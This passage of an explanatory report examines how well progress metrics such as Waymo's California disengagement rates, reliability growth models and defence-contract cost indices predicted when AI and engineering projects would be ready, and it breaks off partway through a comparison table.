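# How Well AI Projects' Own Progress Metrics Predicted When Their Systems Would Be Ready

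## What a project's own curve is asked to predict

An AI project usually tracks its progress with a metric, and people inside and outside the project extend that metric's curve to estimate when the system will be ready. In January 2018, Keeney, an analyst at the investment firm ARK Invest, did this for the self-driving car company Waymo in *Why Has Waymo Taken So Long to Commercialize Autonomous Taxis?* (Keeney, 2018). Keeney put Waymo's test cars at roughly 5,000 miles between human interventions, noted that this distance had tripled from 2015 to 2016, and concluded that if it kept growing at a slightly slower rate, the cars should be ready for commercial use by 2019.

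Such a forecast is based on an *in-project metric*, a number that a development team uses to track its own system. Self-driving teams count miles between takeovers, the makers of game-playing programs estimate a rating from wins and losses, and the builders of question-answering systems measure the share of correct answers. A *trajectory* is the metric's values plotted against time, testing effort or computing power. A team can extend a trajectory in minutes to predict a date, and budgets or launch plans may then depend on that date. AI labs now face the same task with more at stake, because they want to predict when a language model will acquire a dangerous ability.

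Keeney's forecast depends on three judgements: that the curve will continue, that the threshold is the right one, and that the metric will still measure how well the cars do the job under real conditions. Any of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

There is decent evidence that technological curves often continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and found the long-run trends fairly consistent. Trends sometimes broke, but not so sharply or so often that forecasting was useless. Extrapolation is riskier for a single project's software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that even when the failure rate has been falling, one bad update can raise it sharply. A formula fitted to the old trend won't reflect the increase until the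 next failure arrives sooner than expected. They accept trend-fitting for planning road tests but reject it as a basis for safety claims.

The *threshold* is the value of the metric that the forecaster takes to mean "ready". Keeney borrowed two from ordinary cars, which break down about once every 50,000 miles and crash about once every 240,000. He matched the breakdown figure to failures the car detects itself and the crash figure to failures it does not notice. A metric that triples every year takes about 1.4 years to climb from 50,000 to 240,000, so the choice of threshold moves the forecast date by that much. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a more complicated test with twelve acceptance criteria, and denies that any single metric can settle whether a self-driving car is safe. An outsider who uses one threshold for one metric is therefore simplifying a good deal.

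Finally, the metric is a *proxy* for the thing that matters, and the two can move separately. California requires companies to report each *disengagement*, when a test car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over because the technology has failed or safety demands it. The rate of disengagements should fall as the cars improve. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that it can also fall because drivers come to trust the car and intervene less, even if the software has not changed. Zhao and colleagues describe errors in both directions. Drivers may take over because the ride is uncomfortable, which inflates the count, and the count misses dangerous moments that neither driver nor car recognises and that pass harmlessly by luck.

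Proxies also become less reliable when the *operating conditions* change, meaning the places, rules, opponents or tasks involved in testing or using the system. For a car, these include roads, weather and time of day; for a game-playing program, they include the rules in force and who may play against it. The resulting error can make a system look worse as well as better. Keeney suspected that Waymo was testing on the hardest streets it could find and would launch on easier ones. If so, the disengagement rate understated how well the cars would perform in service.

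### Putting a date on "ready"

*Readiness* here means the point at which the system does the intended job under real conditions. Nobody can observe that point directly, so inside a company "ready" is a decision about risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an evaluation of the risk that remains in a new deployment, and Waymo says it checks its predictions of that risk against data gathered after launch. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) says that readiness is "not a one-time event" and that each determination covers one configuration of the system, one use and one set of operating conditions, so approval for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may not carry over to roads with mixed speeds.

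A forecast of readiness therefore needs to be tied to an event that happens on a known date and that people other than the developers can see, such as a public launch or a match against a strong opponent. The forecaster has to say which event, because events with similar names test different things.

Waymo's history shows how far apart the possible milestones for readiness can be. In December 2018 Waymo (2018) opened a commercial service to hundreds of existing riders, with trained drivers supervising the cars. Brad Templeton's *Robocar Year in Review for 2018* called this a "non-launch". In the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), the company began carrying a few hundred selected customers without safety drivers. These customers had agreed not to talk about the rides. Waymo (2020) started opening driverless rides to the general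 public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020. A forecast that Waymo would be ready in 2019 looks right if readiness means the supervised launch or the private rides, but too early if it means the public driverless service.

The distinction between a supervised and an unsupervised car matters because a safety driver can still prevent the software's mistakes from causing an accident. California law makes this distinction too. The state's utilities regulator, the CPUC (2022), has four permits for passenger service, depending on whether a safety driver must be present and whether the company is running a pilot or a deployment with paid fares. In February 2022, sixteen months after the Phoenix opening, Waymo received a permit to charge passengers in San Francisco with a safety driver in the car. Its competitor Cruise received the same type of permit, restricted to selected San Francisco streets between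 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at no more than 30 mph. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain.

An exhibition match tests a game-playing program against only a few opponents, once, under agreed rules. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0. OpenAI acknowledged in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that one such match does not prove a broad understanding of the game, so it opened the program to all comers for four days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting those that its opponents abandoned, but 29 teams found ways to beat it. An earlier OpenAI program, which played a one-against-one version of the game, did worse against the public. It had beaten leading professionals in August 2017, and one of them called it unbeatable. OpenAI then reported in *More on Dota 2* (2017) that players at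 a public event, over more than 1,000 games, had found three kinds of trick that defeated it.

These outside events are the best available evidence of readiness, but they may come some months before or after a system is ready. Companies choose most of the dates, and Keeney thought competition gave Waymo enough reason to launch early. A regulator can also delay a system that works.

### How to score a forecast

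The most direct score is the error in the metric, which is the forecast value minus the value the project later recorded at the same date or after the same amount of testing. Researchers can compute it for past data by *backtesting*, which means fitting a method to the early part of a series and scoring it on the later part. In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) fitted a standard engineering formula for falling failure rates to the first two-thirds of Waymo's and Cruise's monthly disengagement records, then compared its predictions with the final third. The formula predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, though Merkel judged both results broadly consistent with the data. A backtest is a stricter test than checking the fit to the whole series, because the later data cannot influence the curve.

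Merkel's exercise still tests only whether disengagements follow a smooth curve, and leaves open what rate would make a car fit to drive alone. Farmer and Lafond needed neither a proxy nor a threshold because they forecast unit costs, which were what they cared about.

Most readers of a forecast want to know the error in its date, which depends on the slope of the curve as well as on the error in the metric. Suppose a metric reaches only half its forecast value. A project whose metric triples every year makes up the shortfall in under eight months, while one whose metric grows 20% a year needs almost four years. Modest errors in a metric become large errors in a date wherever progress slows near the threshold. If the event has not yet happened, only the minimum error in the date is known, and it grows each month. These problems also affect the engineering formulas that turn a curve into a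 date.

A forecast should also say how uncertain it is, and here the test is whether the stated range covered the outcome. Farmer and Lafond warn that single-valued forecasts can be dangerous when uncertainty is large, and they show why the range must widen with the horizon. In the simpler version of their model the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, moves each year by a steady drift μ and a random shock *n*:

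*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

The shocks accumulate, so a forecast made τ years ahead misses by the sum of τ shocks plus τ times the error in the estimated drift. Pooling the errors from all 53 technologies allows the method to produce estimates such as a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported a compatible result. Of nine attributes of past forecasts, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

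Few forecasts about AI projects can be scored this way. ARK Invest estimated how a delay of the driverless taxi from 2019 to 2022 would change the size of the market, but gave no probability for the delay. In June 2018 OpenAI announced that it aimed to beat a team of top professionals that August, with a limited set of game characters, and added, "We may not succeed". OpenAI specified the event, the month and the operating conditions, which is more than most forecasters do, but "may not" could mean a 10% chance of failure or a 70% one. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by a grant-making organisation of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, found that forecasters rarely stated their confidence in numbers, often worded their predictions too vaguely to check, and seldom left a simple baseline, such as a straight-line extrapolation, against which to judge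 their skill. Forecasts about AI projects have the same faults, though they mostly cover shorter periods.

Even a well-stated range is hard to judge from one case. If the outcome falls outside a forecaster's 90% interval, the forecast may have been bad, or this may be the one miss in ten that the forecaster expected. Telling the two apart requires many forecasts made by the same method, and AI projects have produced few.

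### Whose curves survive, and who extended them

The cases are few and are not a random sample. Twenty companies filed California test reports for 2017, but Merkel could use only those from Waymo and Cruise, because none of the others had driven 10,000 miles in the state. Neither company had yet sought approval to run without a safety driver, so the data covered only levels of reliability well below what a commercial service needs.

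When publication is voluntary, a project's success affects what it publishes. OpenAI released the rating curve of its one-against-one program, which it called "surprisingly linear", five days after the program beat a former world champion on stage. It might not have published the curve if the program had lost. OpenAI calculated the later Dota 2 curve afterwards, scoring every earlier version of the program under the final version of the game, although the earlier ones had trained under different rules. A backtest on that curve would therefore use figures that the team did not have at the time. California's reports are valuable because the law requires them from weak projects as well as strong ones, but they cover only California roads, and Waymo was moving much of its testing to Arizona, which required no such disclosure.

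It also matters who extrapolates, and forecasts about AI projects come from both outsiders and insiders. Outsiders reading a team's data cannot see when the team changed its routes or how much it fixed in simulation. Insiders can see all that, but they have money and reputation at stake. Farmer and Lafond list vested interest among the sources of bias in expert opinion and cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that stayed too low by a factor of about three for decades.

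| Case | Metric | Who made the forecast or set the target |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Miles between disengagements | Outsiders: an investment firm and academic researchers |
| Cruise and Tesla | Disengagements or driver interventions | Outsiders drew most of the curves; company executives announced dates |
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | Chess rating against search speed | The team |
| Programs for Dota 2, Go and StarCraft | Rating from games | The teams, which mostly published their curves after a win |
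| Watson (a television quiz), Todai Robot (Japanese university entrance exams), Aristo (school science exams) | Accuracy or exam score | The teams |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's language model | Prediction error and success on coding problems | The team, before training finished |
| Dangerous abilities of language models | Scores on safety evaluations | The labs, alongside outside evaluators |

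## Engineering methods for dating a target from progress data

Software engineers faced Keeney's problem long before anyone tested a self-driving car. A telephone company, for example, needed to know when a program would fail rarely enough to be released. Engineers developed *reliability growth models*, formulas for how a system's failure rate falls as developers find and fix faults. *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement* (Musa and Okumoto, 1984) proposed the model that Merkel later applied to Waymo's and Cruise's disengagements.

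Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, explain the idea for working engineers. A *failure* is a run whose output does not meet the requirements, and a *fault* is the defect in the program that causes it. Testers should choose inputs in the proportions in which users will supply them, called the *operational profile*. They measure testing by the program's running time, because software can fail only while it runs. For cars, Merkel replaces running time with miles driven. Failures then occur at random around an average rate.

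### How the failure rate falls

Let τ be the test miles driven so far and μ the expected number of failures found in them (μ no longer means the drift in Farmer and Lafond's cost model). Let λ be the current failure rate per mile and λ₀ the rate at the start. The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that each failure found lowers the rate by the same proportion, which a constant θ sets:

λ(μ) = λ₀ · exp(−θμ)

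If θ is 0.005, each failure found and fixed lowers the current failure rate by about half a percent. Early fixes therefore reduce the rate more than late ones in absolute terms. Musa and Ackerman say this happens because engineers tend to find and fix faults in the most heavily used parts of a program first.

The failure rate is also the speed at which failures accumulate, so dμ/dτ = λ₀ · exp(−θμ). Moving the μ terms to the left gives exp(θμ) dμ = λ₀ dτ. Integrating both sides from zero gives (exp(θμ) − 1)/θ = λ₀τ, and solving for μ gives the expected number of failures after τ miles:

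μ(τ) = (1/θ) · ln(1 + λ₀θτ)

The slope of this curve is the failure rate after τ miles, λ₀/(1 + λ₀θτ). Its reciprocal is the distance between failures:

1/λ(τ) = 1/λ₀ + θτ

So the distance between failures grows linearly, by θ miles for every test mile. A forecaster who expects it to double every year is being much more optimistic, unless testing is also growing fast.

An invented example shows how slow linear improvement can be. Suppose a car starts at 1,000 miles between failures and θ is 0.005. After two million test miles it has reached 11,000 miles between failures, an elevenfold improvement. To reach 240,000, the crash figure that Keeney borrowed from ordinary cars, it needs about 48 million test miles in total. The team would find about 480 failures in the first two million miles and only about 620 more in the next 46 million.

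Musa and Ackerman also describe a "basic" model, in which every fix lowers the failure rate by the same *amount*. It suits software whose faults are all equally likely to cause a failure. The total number of failures, ν₀, is then finite, and the distance between failures grows exponentially with testing, as (1/λ₀) · exp(λ₀τ/ν₀). With ν₀ set at 200, the imaginary car's initial failure rate and the improvement from its first fix are the same as before, but it reaches 240,000 miles between failures after only 1.1 million test miles.

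Early data can hardly distinguish the two models. Over the first 100,000 miles, the basic model predicts about 79 failures and the Musa-Okumoto model about 81, but random variation would change either count by about nine. At that stage, both curves could fit a team's data well, and the team still wouldn't know whether its target was one million or 48 million miles away.

Another family of models produces an S-shaped curve of failures found. The count rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, on the theory that testers need time to learn where a product breaks. The Gompertz model, one of this family, has the formula

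μ(τ) = a · k^(b^τ)

where *a* is the total number of failures that testers will ever find, and *k* and *b* are constants between 0 and 1. While testers are still learning, failures become more frequent, so a forecaster who extends the early trend would conclude that the system is getting worse. After the bend, the model becomes optimistic, because the failure rate heads for zero roughly exponentially. The Musa-Okumoto model sets no such ceiling on the number of failures. Merkel found that it fitted the car data better than the Gompertz model did.

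### From test miles to a date

A growth model relates reliability to the amount of testing, so predicting a calendar date also requires a forecast of how fast testing will go. Musa and Ackerman first estimate the remaining running time and then convert it into days, based on the testers and computers available. In their worked example, a program has failed 98 times in 11 hours of running time, spread over 73 days. It most likely needs another 3.3 days to reach its target. The 95% limits span a tenfold range, from 0.9 to 9.5 days, even though the model estimates that the program is only about five failures short of its target.

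For a test fleet, the conversion depends on how many miles the cars will drive. If the imaginary car's fleet drives two million miles every year, the remaining 46 million miles take about 23 years. If the fleet drives two million miles next year and then doubles its mileage annually, they take about four and a half years. The difference comes entirely from the size of the fleet, since the engineering is equally good in both cases.

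This also suggests one way a steady yearly doubling can arise. If the distance between failures grows linearly with cumulative mileage, and that mileage doubles each year, the distance soon doubles each year too. An outsider who plots that distance by year sees exponential progress and may attribute it to better software. The doubling ends once the company stops adding cars, even if its engineers fix faults as well as before. A forecaster who has only the yearly figures should therefore check whether testing grew at the same pace.

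If the metric really does grow exponentially, a simple formula gives the effect of choosing the wrong threshold. Let *m*₀ be today's value and *D* the doubling time, so that the value after time *t* is *m*₀ · 2^(*t*/*D*). It reaches a threshold *M* when *t* = *D* · log₂(*M*/*m*₀). If the correct threshold is *k* times larger, the date moves by

date error = *D* · log₂(*k*)

If a metric doubles every year, a threshold that is off by a factor of two moves the forecast date by one year, and one that is off by a factor of ten moves it by 3.3 years. Keeney's metric doubled about every 7.6 months, so the choice between the two thresholds changed that forecast only modestly. The same formula applies when the threshold is right but the metric overstates the system's performance by a factor of *k*.

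With exponential growth, then, even a large mistake about the threshold shifts the predicted date relatively little. A mistake about the growth rate matters more, because the waiting time is proportional to the doubling time, *D*. If *D* turns out to be two years instead of one, the wait doubles. With linear growth, mistakes about the threshold also shift the date substantially. The table continues the invented example from the point where the car has driven two million test miles and fails once every 11,000 miles.

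| Assumption | Time to reach 240,000 miles between failures | Extra time if the right threshold is 480,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto model, two million test miles every year | about 23 years | 24 years |
| Musa-Okumoto model, two million test miles next year, doubling annually | about 4.5 years | 1 year |
| Distance between failures doubles every year | about 4.5 years | 1 year |

### Rare failures with many causes

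Late progress is slow when the remaining failures are rare and each has its own cause. For example, two cars might each fail once every 100,000 miles. If the first car has a single fault, its engineers should find it after about 100,000 miles, and fixing it eliminates the failures. The second car has a hundred faults, each of which occurs once every ten million miles. Its engineers also see a failure after about 100,000 miles, but fixing that fault raises the distance between failures to only 101,000 miles. To double the distance, they must find and fix fifty faults, which takes about seven million miles.

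The in-project metric is identical for the two cars, although one needs about seventy times as much testing as the other to make substantial progress. A log of what caused each failure would help to tell them apart. If most recent failures repeat a known problem, a few fixes may improve the metric sharply. If nearly every failure is new, the curve is likely to flatten, however steep it has been so far. Driving on public roads probably resembles the second case, because there are a great many odd combinations of weather, road layout and other people's behaviour, each of them rare.

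Rare failures are also hard to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. Let *R* be the probability of getting through one mile without a fatal crash. The probability of *n* such miles in a row is *R*ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the car is at least as reliable as *R*, a tester needs enough miles that a worse car would have been unlikely to get through them all:

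*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's whole fleet, which later became Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million autonomous miles from 2009 to 2015.

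The 275 million miles assume that the cars kill no one during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, would take 11 billion miles. Common failures take far fewer miles to measure. People have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one are enough to show that the cars match the human rate, and the hundred cars could drive that far in a month.

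These calculations treat the car as a fixed product. Merkel objects that no company would leave its software unchanged for so long, and proposes growth models, which include the record of earlier versions in the estimate for the current one. This makes the calculation feasible, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which early data may not determine. The result also concerns disengagements, and nobody has established how closely these track deaths. Zhao and colleagues' objection to treating a fitted trend as proof of safety therefore still applies to growth models.

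By the same arithmetic, any progress curve becomes imprecise near a demanding threshold. A fleet that drives two million miles a year has about 180 failures annually at one every 11,000 miles, but only about eight at one every 240,000. Chance alone would typically move a count of eight by about three in either direction, so one year's data could easily hide an improvement of a third, or show one that hadn't happened. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring the rate to within 20% at that stage would take 23 million miles.

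### How growth models did on real software

Growth models have forecast well under favourable conditions. Musa and Ackerman describe Dennis Christenson's work at AT&T on electronic telephone switches. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) reports that the switches' software ran to several million lines. Christenson counted new problems reported by customers and found that θ barely changed from one release to the next. For a new release, he could therefore take θ from earlier ones and estimate the starting failure rate from 13 weeks of trial use. Over two years in the field, the predicted failure rate for one release was never more than 13% above the actual rate. For the next release, the prediction was 5% too high after one year.

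Conditions favoured Christenson's forecast. The switches ran around the clock, the trial customers used them much as later customers would, and θ, the parameter that is hardest to estimate from early data, came from previous releases. A team building the first system of its kind has no earlier release to take θ from.

Another of Musa and Ackerman's cases shows how much a test metric can differ from performance in use. Drake and Wolting at Hewlett-Packard tested the built-in software of a new computer terminal. The engineers were trying to break it, so it failed far more often for them than for customers. Drake and Wolting compared the test results with nine months of field records and found that the failure rate in testing was 47,805 times the rate in the field. They applied this correction to a second terminal and predicted a failure rate of 1.41% a year. The observed rate was 1.58%. The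 prediction was about a tenth too low, which is excellent after so large a correction, but without the first terminal's field records, the test results would have been useless for predicting customers' failure rate.

Success stories may partly reflect selection, so broader comparisons are more informative. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data*, Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013) applied eight growth models to 50 sets of failure records. Twenty-two sets came from system tests of commercial or other closed software, ten from such software in use, and 18 from open-source projects. They fitted each model to the first two-thirds of a record and used it to predict the final number of failures. The table gives the share of records on which a model fitted the early data closely and came within 10% of the final total.

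| Model | System tests | Software in use | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | 12 of 22 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 18 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 of 22 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 18 |
| Gompertz (S-shaped) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 18 |

The Musa-Okumoto model was the best of the eight on closed software, but its predictions still missed about half the time. It was nearly useless on open-source projects, where it usually predicted too many failures. Ullah and colleagues suggest that volunteers may be slow to react to a new release, which would produce an S-shaped curve. They admit, however, that the open-source records also mixed testing with ordinary use.

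A close fit to past data did not guarantee a good prediction. The Musa-Okumoto model fitted all 50 records closely, but its fit to two-thirds of the points would have given a manager little warning of which forecasts were about to fail. *Selecting the Best Reliability Model to Predict Residual Defects* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetro', 2015) later tested a method for choosing among the models, using open-source software. The method picked the best model in 17 of 21 cases and the second best in the other four. That is useful, although the best of several models can still be wrong.

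A test based on final totals is also fairly lenient, because much of the total is already known when the forecaster makes the prediction. Suppose 800 of an eventual 1,000 failures have occurred. A forecast of 300 more is 50% too high for the remaining period but only 10% too high for the total. Dating a launch requires the failure rate at the end of the curve, and an accurate total is weak evidence that a forecast gets that rate right.

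### Cost and schedule on large contracts

Large engineering projects also measure progress by the work done instead of the failures found. In *earned value management*, the planners give every piece of work a budget before it starts. When the contractor finishes a piece, the project "earns" that budget, whatever the work actually cost. The *cost performance index* is the budgeted cost of the finished work divided by its actual cost. If a contractor has spent $25 million on work budgeted at $20 million, the index is 0.8. If the index stays at 0.8, a contract budgeted at $100 million will cost $125 million.

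The forecast depends on the index staying stable. Christensen and Heise, in *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), tested this assumption on 155 American defence contracts for systems ranging from torpedoes to satellites. They called the index stable if its highest and lowest values between a given point and the end of the contract differed by less than 0.2. The index was stable from the 20% completion point in 134 of the contracts, and from the halfway point in 153. Project managers turned this into a rule of thumb that a project's efficiency hardly changes after the first fifth of the work.

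Much of that stability arises because the index is cumulative. Each new month carries less weight than the last, so even a bad month late in a contract barely moves it. Christensen and Heise acknowledge this. When they calculated the index separately for each three-month period, only 6% of contracts had a stable index after the halfway point. Contractors' efficiency varied considerably, but the running average hid the variation. A cumulative figure may still forecast the final cost well, since the final cost is also cumulative, but it is a poor guide to how fast a team is working now. The same caution applies to any AI metric that averages over a project's whole history.

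The index also tended to drift downwards. A Pentagon review of more than 500 contracts, cited in Christensen's *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, concluded that a contract over budget when 15% complete was highly unlikely to recover. The drift was weaker in later contracts. *EAC Evaluation Methods* (Christensen and Templin, 2002) compared the index at 20% complete with its final value for 240 contracts. Among contracts that ended before 1992, the average absolute change was 0.085, and the index usually fell. Among those that began after 1991, the average absolute change was 0.067, with no significant fall overall.

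Researchers then disagreed about whether the rule was true. Henderson and Zwikael (2008) looked at 45 smaller information technology and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, and found that the index often settled only after 80% of the work was done. Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, traced much of the dispute to definitions. Christensen and Heise counted an index as stable if it moved by less than 0.2, while Henderson and Zwikael required the final value to be within 0.1 of the value at 20% complete. An index that falls from 1.0 at 20% complete to 0.85 at the end passes the first test but fails the second. In a sample of 209 defence contracts, 83% were stable from the 20% point by the looser test and about 55% by the stricter one.

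A forecaster needs the stricter test, because nobody at 20% complete knows whether today's value will be the highest, the lowest or something in between. Petter and colleagues recommend it too, partly for that reason. Even their 55% may be generous, because they left out contracts whose budgets were so out of date that managers had to reset them. These were about a fifth of the contracts available, and Petter and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance which ones they will be.

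Dates were harder to forecast than costs. The traditional schedule index divides the budgeted cost of the work done by the budgeted cost of the work planned to date. Every finished project has done all its planned work, so the index always ends at 1, even when the project is years late. Petter and colleagues used a newer version that compares times instead of money. By the strict test, the cost index was stable for 80% of contracts once they were 55% to 60% complete, depending on the exact definition. The schedule index did not reach that level of stability until contracts were 75% complete.

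Forecasts are worse still for long development projects, which most resemble ambitious AI projects. In *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion*, Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) averaged the cost forecasts for 27 such defence projects. The average forecast came within 10% of the final cost and stayed there only once the projects were about 70% complete. Before then, it was mostly too low.

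All these results depend on a clear definition of "20% complete". A defence contract lists its work in advance, although new tasks sometimes lower the percentage. A team developing a self-driving car has no list of the faults it has yet to find. It can measure what it has spent and how much the car has improved, but it can't calculate the percentage complete because it doesn't know the total amount of work.

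### What progress data adds to a bare estimate

The usual alternative to extending a curve is to ask the people doing the work how long it will take. Psychologists have studied how accurate such estimates are. *Backward planning*, a later article, defines the *planning fallacy* as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In one, students expected to take 33.9 days on average to complete a thesis and took 55.5, or 64% longer, according to the reference page *Planning fallacy*. In another, summarised by Brunnermeier (2008) in *The Planning Fallacy*, more than 100 psychology undergraduates each named two tasks they expected to finish within a week, predicted when they would finish them and said how confident they were.

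The predictions were too optimistic for both academic and everyday tasks. Buehler and colleagues found that this was partly because people imagined how their plan would unfold and paid little attention to how long similar tasks had taken them before. If they did think of earlier delays, they tended to explain them in ways that made them seem irrelevant to the new task. They did not underestimate how long *others* would take. The 64% should not serve as a correction factor for AI projects, because students with a week's work ahead of them are very different from a company with a billion-dollar research programme. The explanation applies more plausibly, since engineers also forecast from plans.

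Forecasts based on progress data counter this habit by including past delays, whether or not anyone thinks they will recur. For example, according to Christensen and Heise, the US Navy's A-12 stealth bomber project had a cost index of 0.76 when the work was 48% complete. To meet its budget, the contractor would have had to do the rest at an index of 1.22, about 1.6 times the efficiency it had achieved so far. Yet its estimate of the final cost was up to $1 billion lower than government analysts' independent estimates. The Secretary of Defense cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, and a Navy inquiry found that both the contractor and the Navy's programme manager had supported unrealistic estimates. The inquiry also criticised the manager for treating the estimate based on the index as the most the project could cost, when experience suggested it was closer to the least.

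## Waymo's disengagement rate and its driverless launch

Waymo's test cars show how well these methods work on an AI system. California requires companies to report disengagements, so anyone can compare Waymo's early disengagement curve with its later record and its launch dates.

### What California counted

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required disengagement reports since 2014. Each report covers December to November and is due on 1 January, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*. A company's first report starts on the day it receives its permit, so Waymo's figure for 2015 also includes some driving in 2014. On the DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), companies give the date, car, type of road and cause of each disengagement, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote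 operator or a passenger initiated it. Companies also report each car's monthly mileage.

Companies need not include simulation, private tracks or driving in other states in their disengagement reports, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). They also don't have to report disengagements under a *deployment permit*, which covers operation beyond testing. The miles driven by a version of the software can therefore drop out of the count when it moves into commercial service, and the rate then covers only what the company is still testing.

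Waymo did not report every switch to manual driving. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* quotes the company's filing for 2016, in which Waymo said that it had "many thousands" of disengagements a year and that most were routine and unrelated to safety, but it reported 124. The published rate depends heavily on which events the company considers relevant to safety.

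The table combines Waymo's own figures with press and trade summaries of the state's data. Approximate counts are the miles divided by the reported rate.

| Reporting year | Test miles in California | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 424,000 | 341 | about 1,250 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
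| 2019 | 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | about 290 | about 8,000 |
| 2023 | 3.7 million | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 3.3 million | 174 | 19,234 |

The distance Waymo's cars drove between disengagements grew every year through 2020, but very unevenly. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* reported a fourfold improvement, from 0.8 disengagements per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. The next year's gain was only 9%. Waymo then reported that the distance between disengagements almost doubled in 2018, while its cars' total mileage more than tripled. The distance rose by a fifth in 2019, when the rate was 0.076 disengagements per thousand miles, and more than doubled in 2020, according to state data in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021).

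Chance explains some of the variation in miles per disengagement. The 2020 figure is based on only 21 disengagements, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. But chance does not explain the stall in 2017. If the average had tripled again that year, Waymo would have had about 23 disengagements over the miles it drove, but it reported 63.

Waymo's average distance between disengagements fell by almost three-quarters in 2021. Choi's *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts* quotes James Jeffs, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, who pointed out that Waymo had moved much more of its testing into San Francisco. He suspected that the dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians had proved difficult. The metric could therefore have fallen without the software getting worse. By 2023 it had partly recovered, to 17,311 miles, according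 to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* that the 2025 figure was better than 2024's. It was still well below the 2020 figure.

### Could the early curve predict the later one?

Merkel used the records up to 2017 to test whether a reliability growth model could have predicted the final third of the data. Waymo's records covered 1.4 million miles and Cruise's about 141,000. The usual way of fitting the Musa-Okumoto model requires the distance between consecutive failures, which the state did not collect. Merkel instead added up the miles and disengagements month by month and chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in the running total.

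When Merkel fitted the Musa-Okumoto model to the whole record, its standard error, roughly the typical gap between the curve and the data, was about 2.5 disengagements for each company. The S-shaped Gompertz model did worse, with standard errors of 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Merkel then fitted both models to the first two-thirds of the months. The Gompertz calculation produced no plausible solution for either company. The Musa-Okumoto model had standard errors of 2.87 for Waymo and 2.77 for Cruise, although Merkel does not specify whether these cover only the final third. Its predictions missed in opposite directions for the two companies, but Merkel called them "surprisingly good", given how much information was missing from the data.

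Cruise's test was harder than Waymo's. Waymo cut its Californian driving towards the end of the period, so the last third of the months added relatively few miles. Cruise was driving more and more, so its curve had to extend much further beyond the data it was based on, and its range of uncertainty was correspondingly wide.

A small error in the running total can also hide a large error in the current rate. A Musa-Okumoto curve drawn through Waymo's totals for 2015 and 2016 predicts 505 disengagements by the end of 2017, only 4% below the actual total of 528. But 465 of those disengagements had happened before 2017. For 2017 alone, the curve predicts 40 disengagements, while Waymo reported 63.

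This calculation is cruder than Merkel's, which used monthly data, but it can be extended using the miles Waymo later drove in California. The next table compares the result with the reported figures and with a metric that triples every year, which is slightly faster growth than Keeney assumed.

| Year | Miles per disengagement, as reported | Musa-Okumoto curve from 2015 and 2016 | Tripling every year from 2016 |
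|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,595 | 8,800 | 15,400 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 13,800 | 46,000 |
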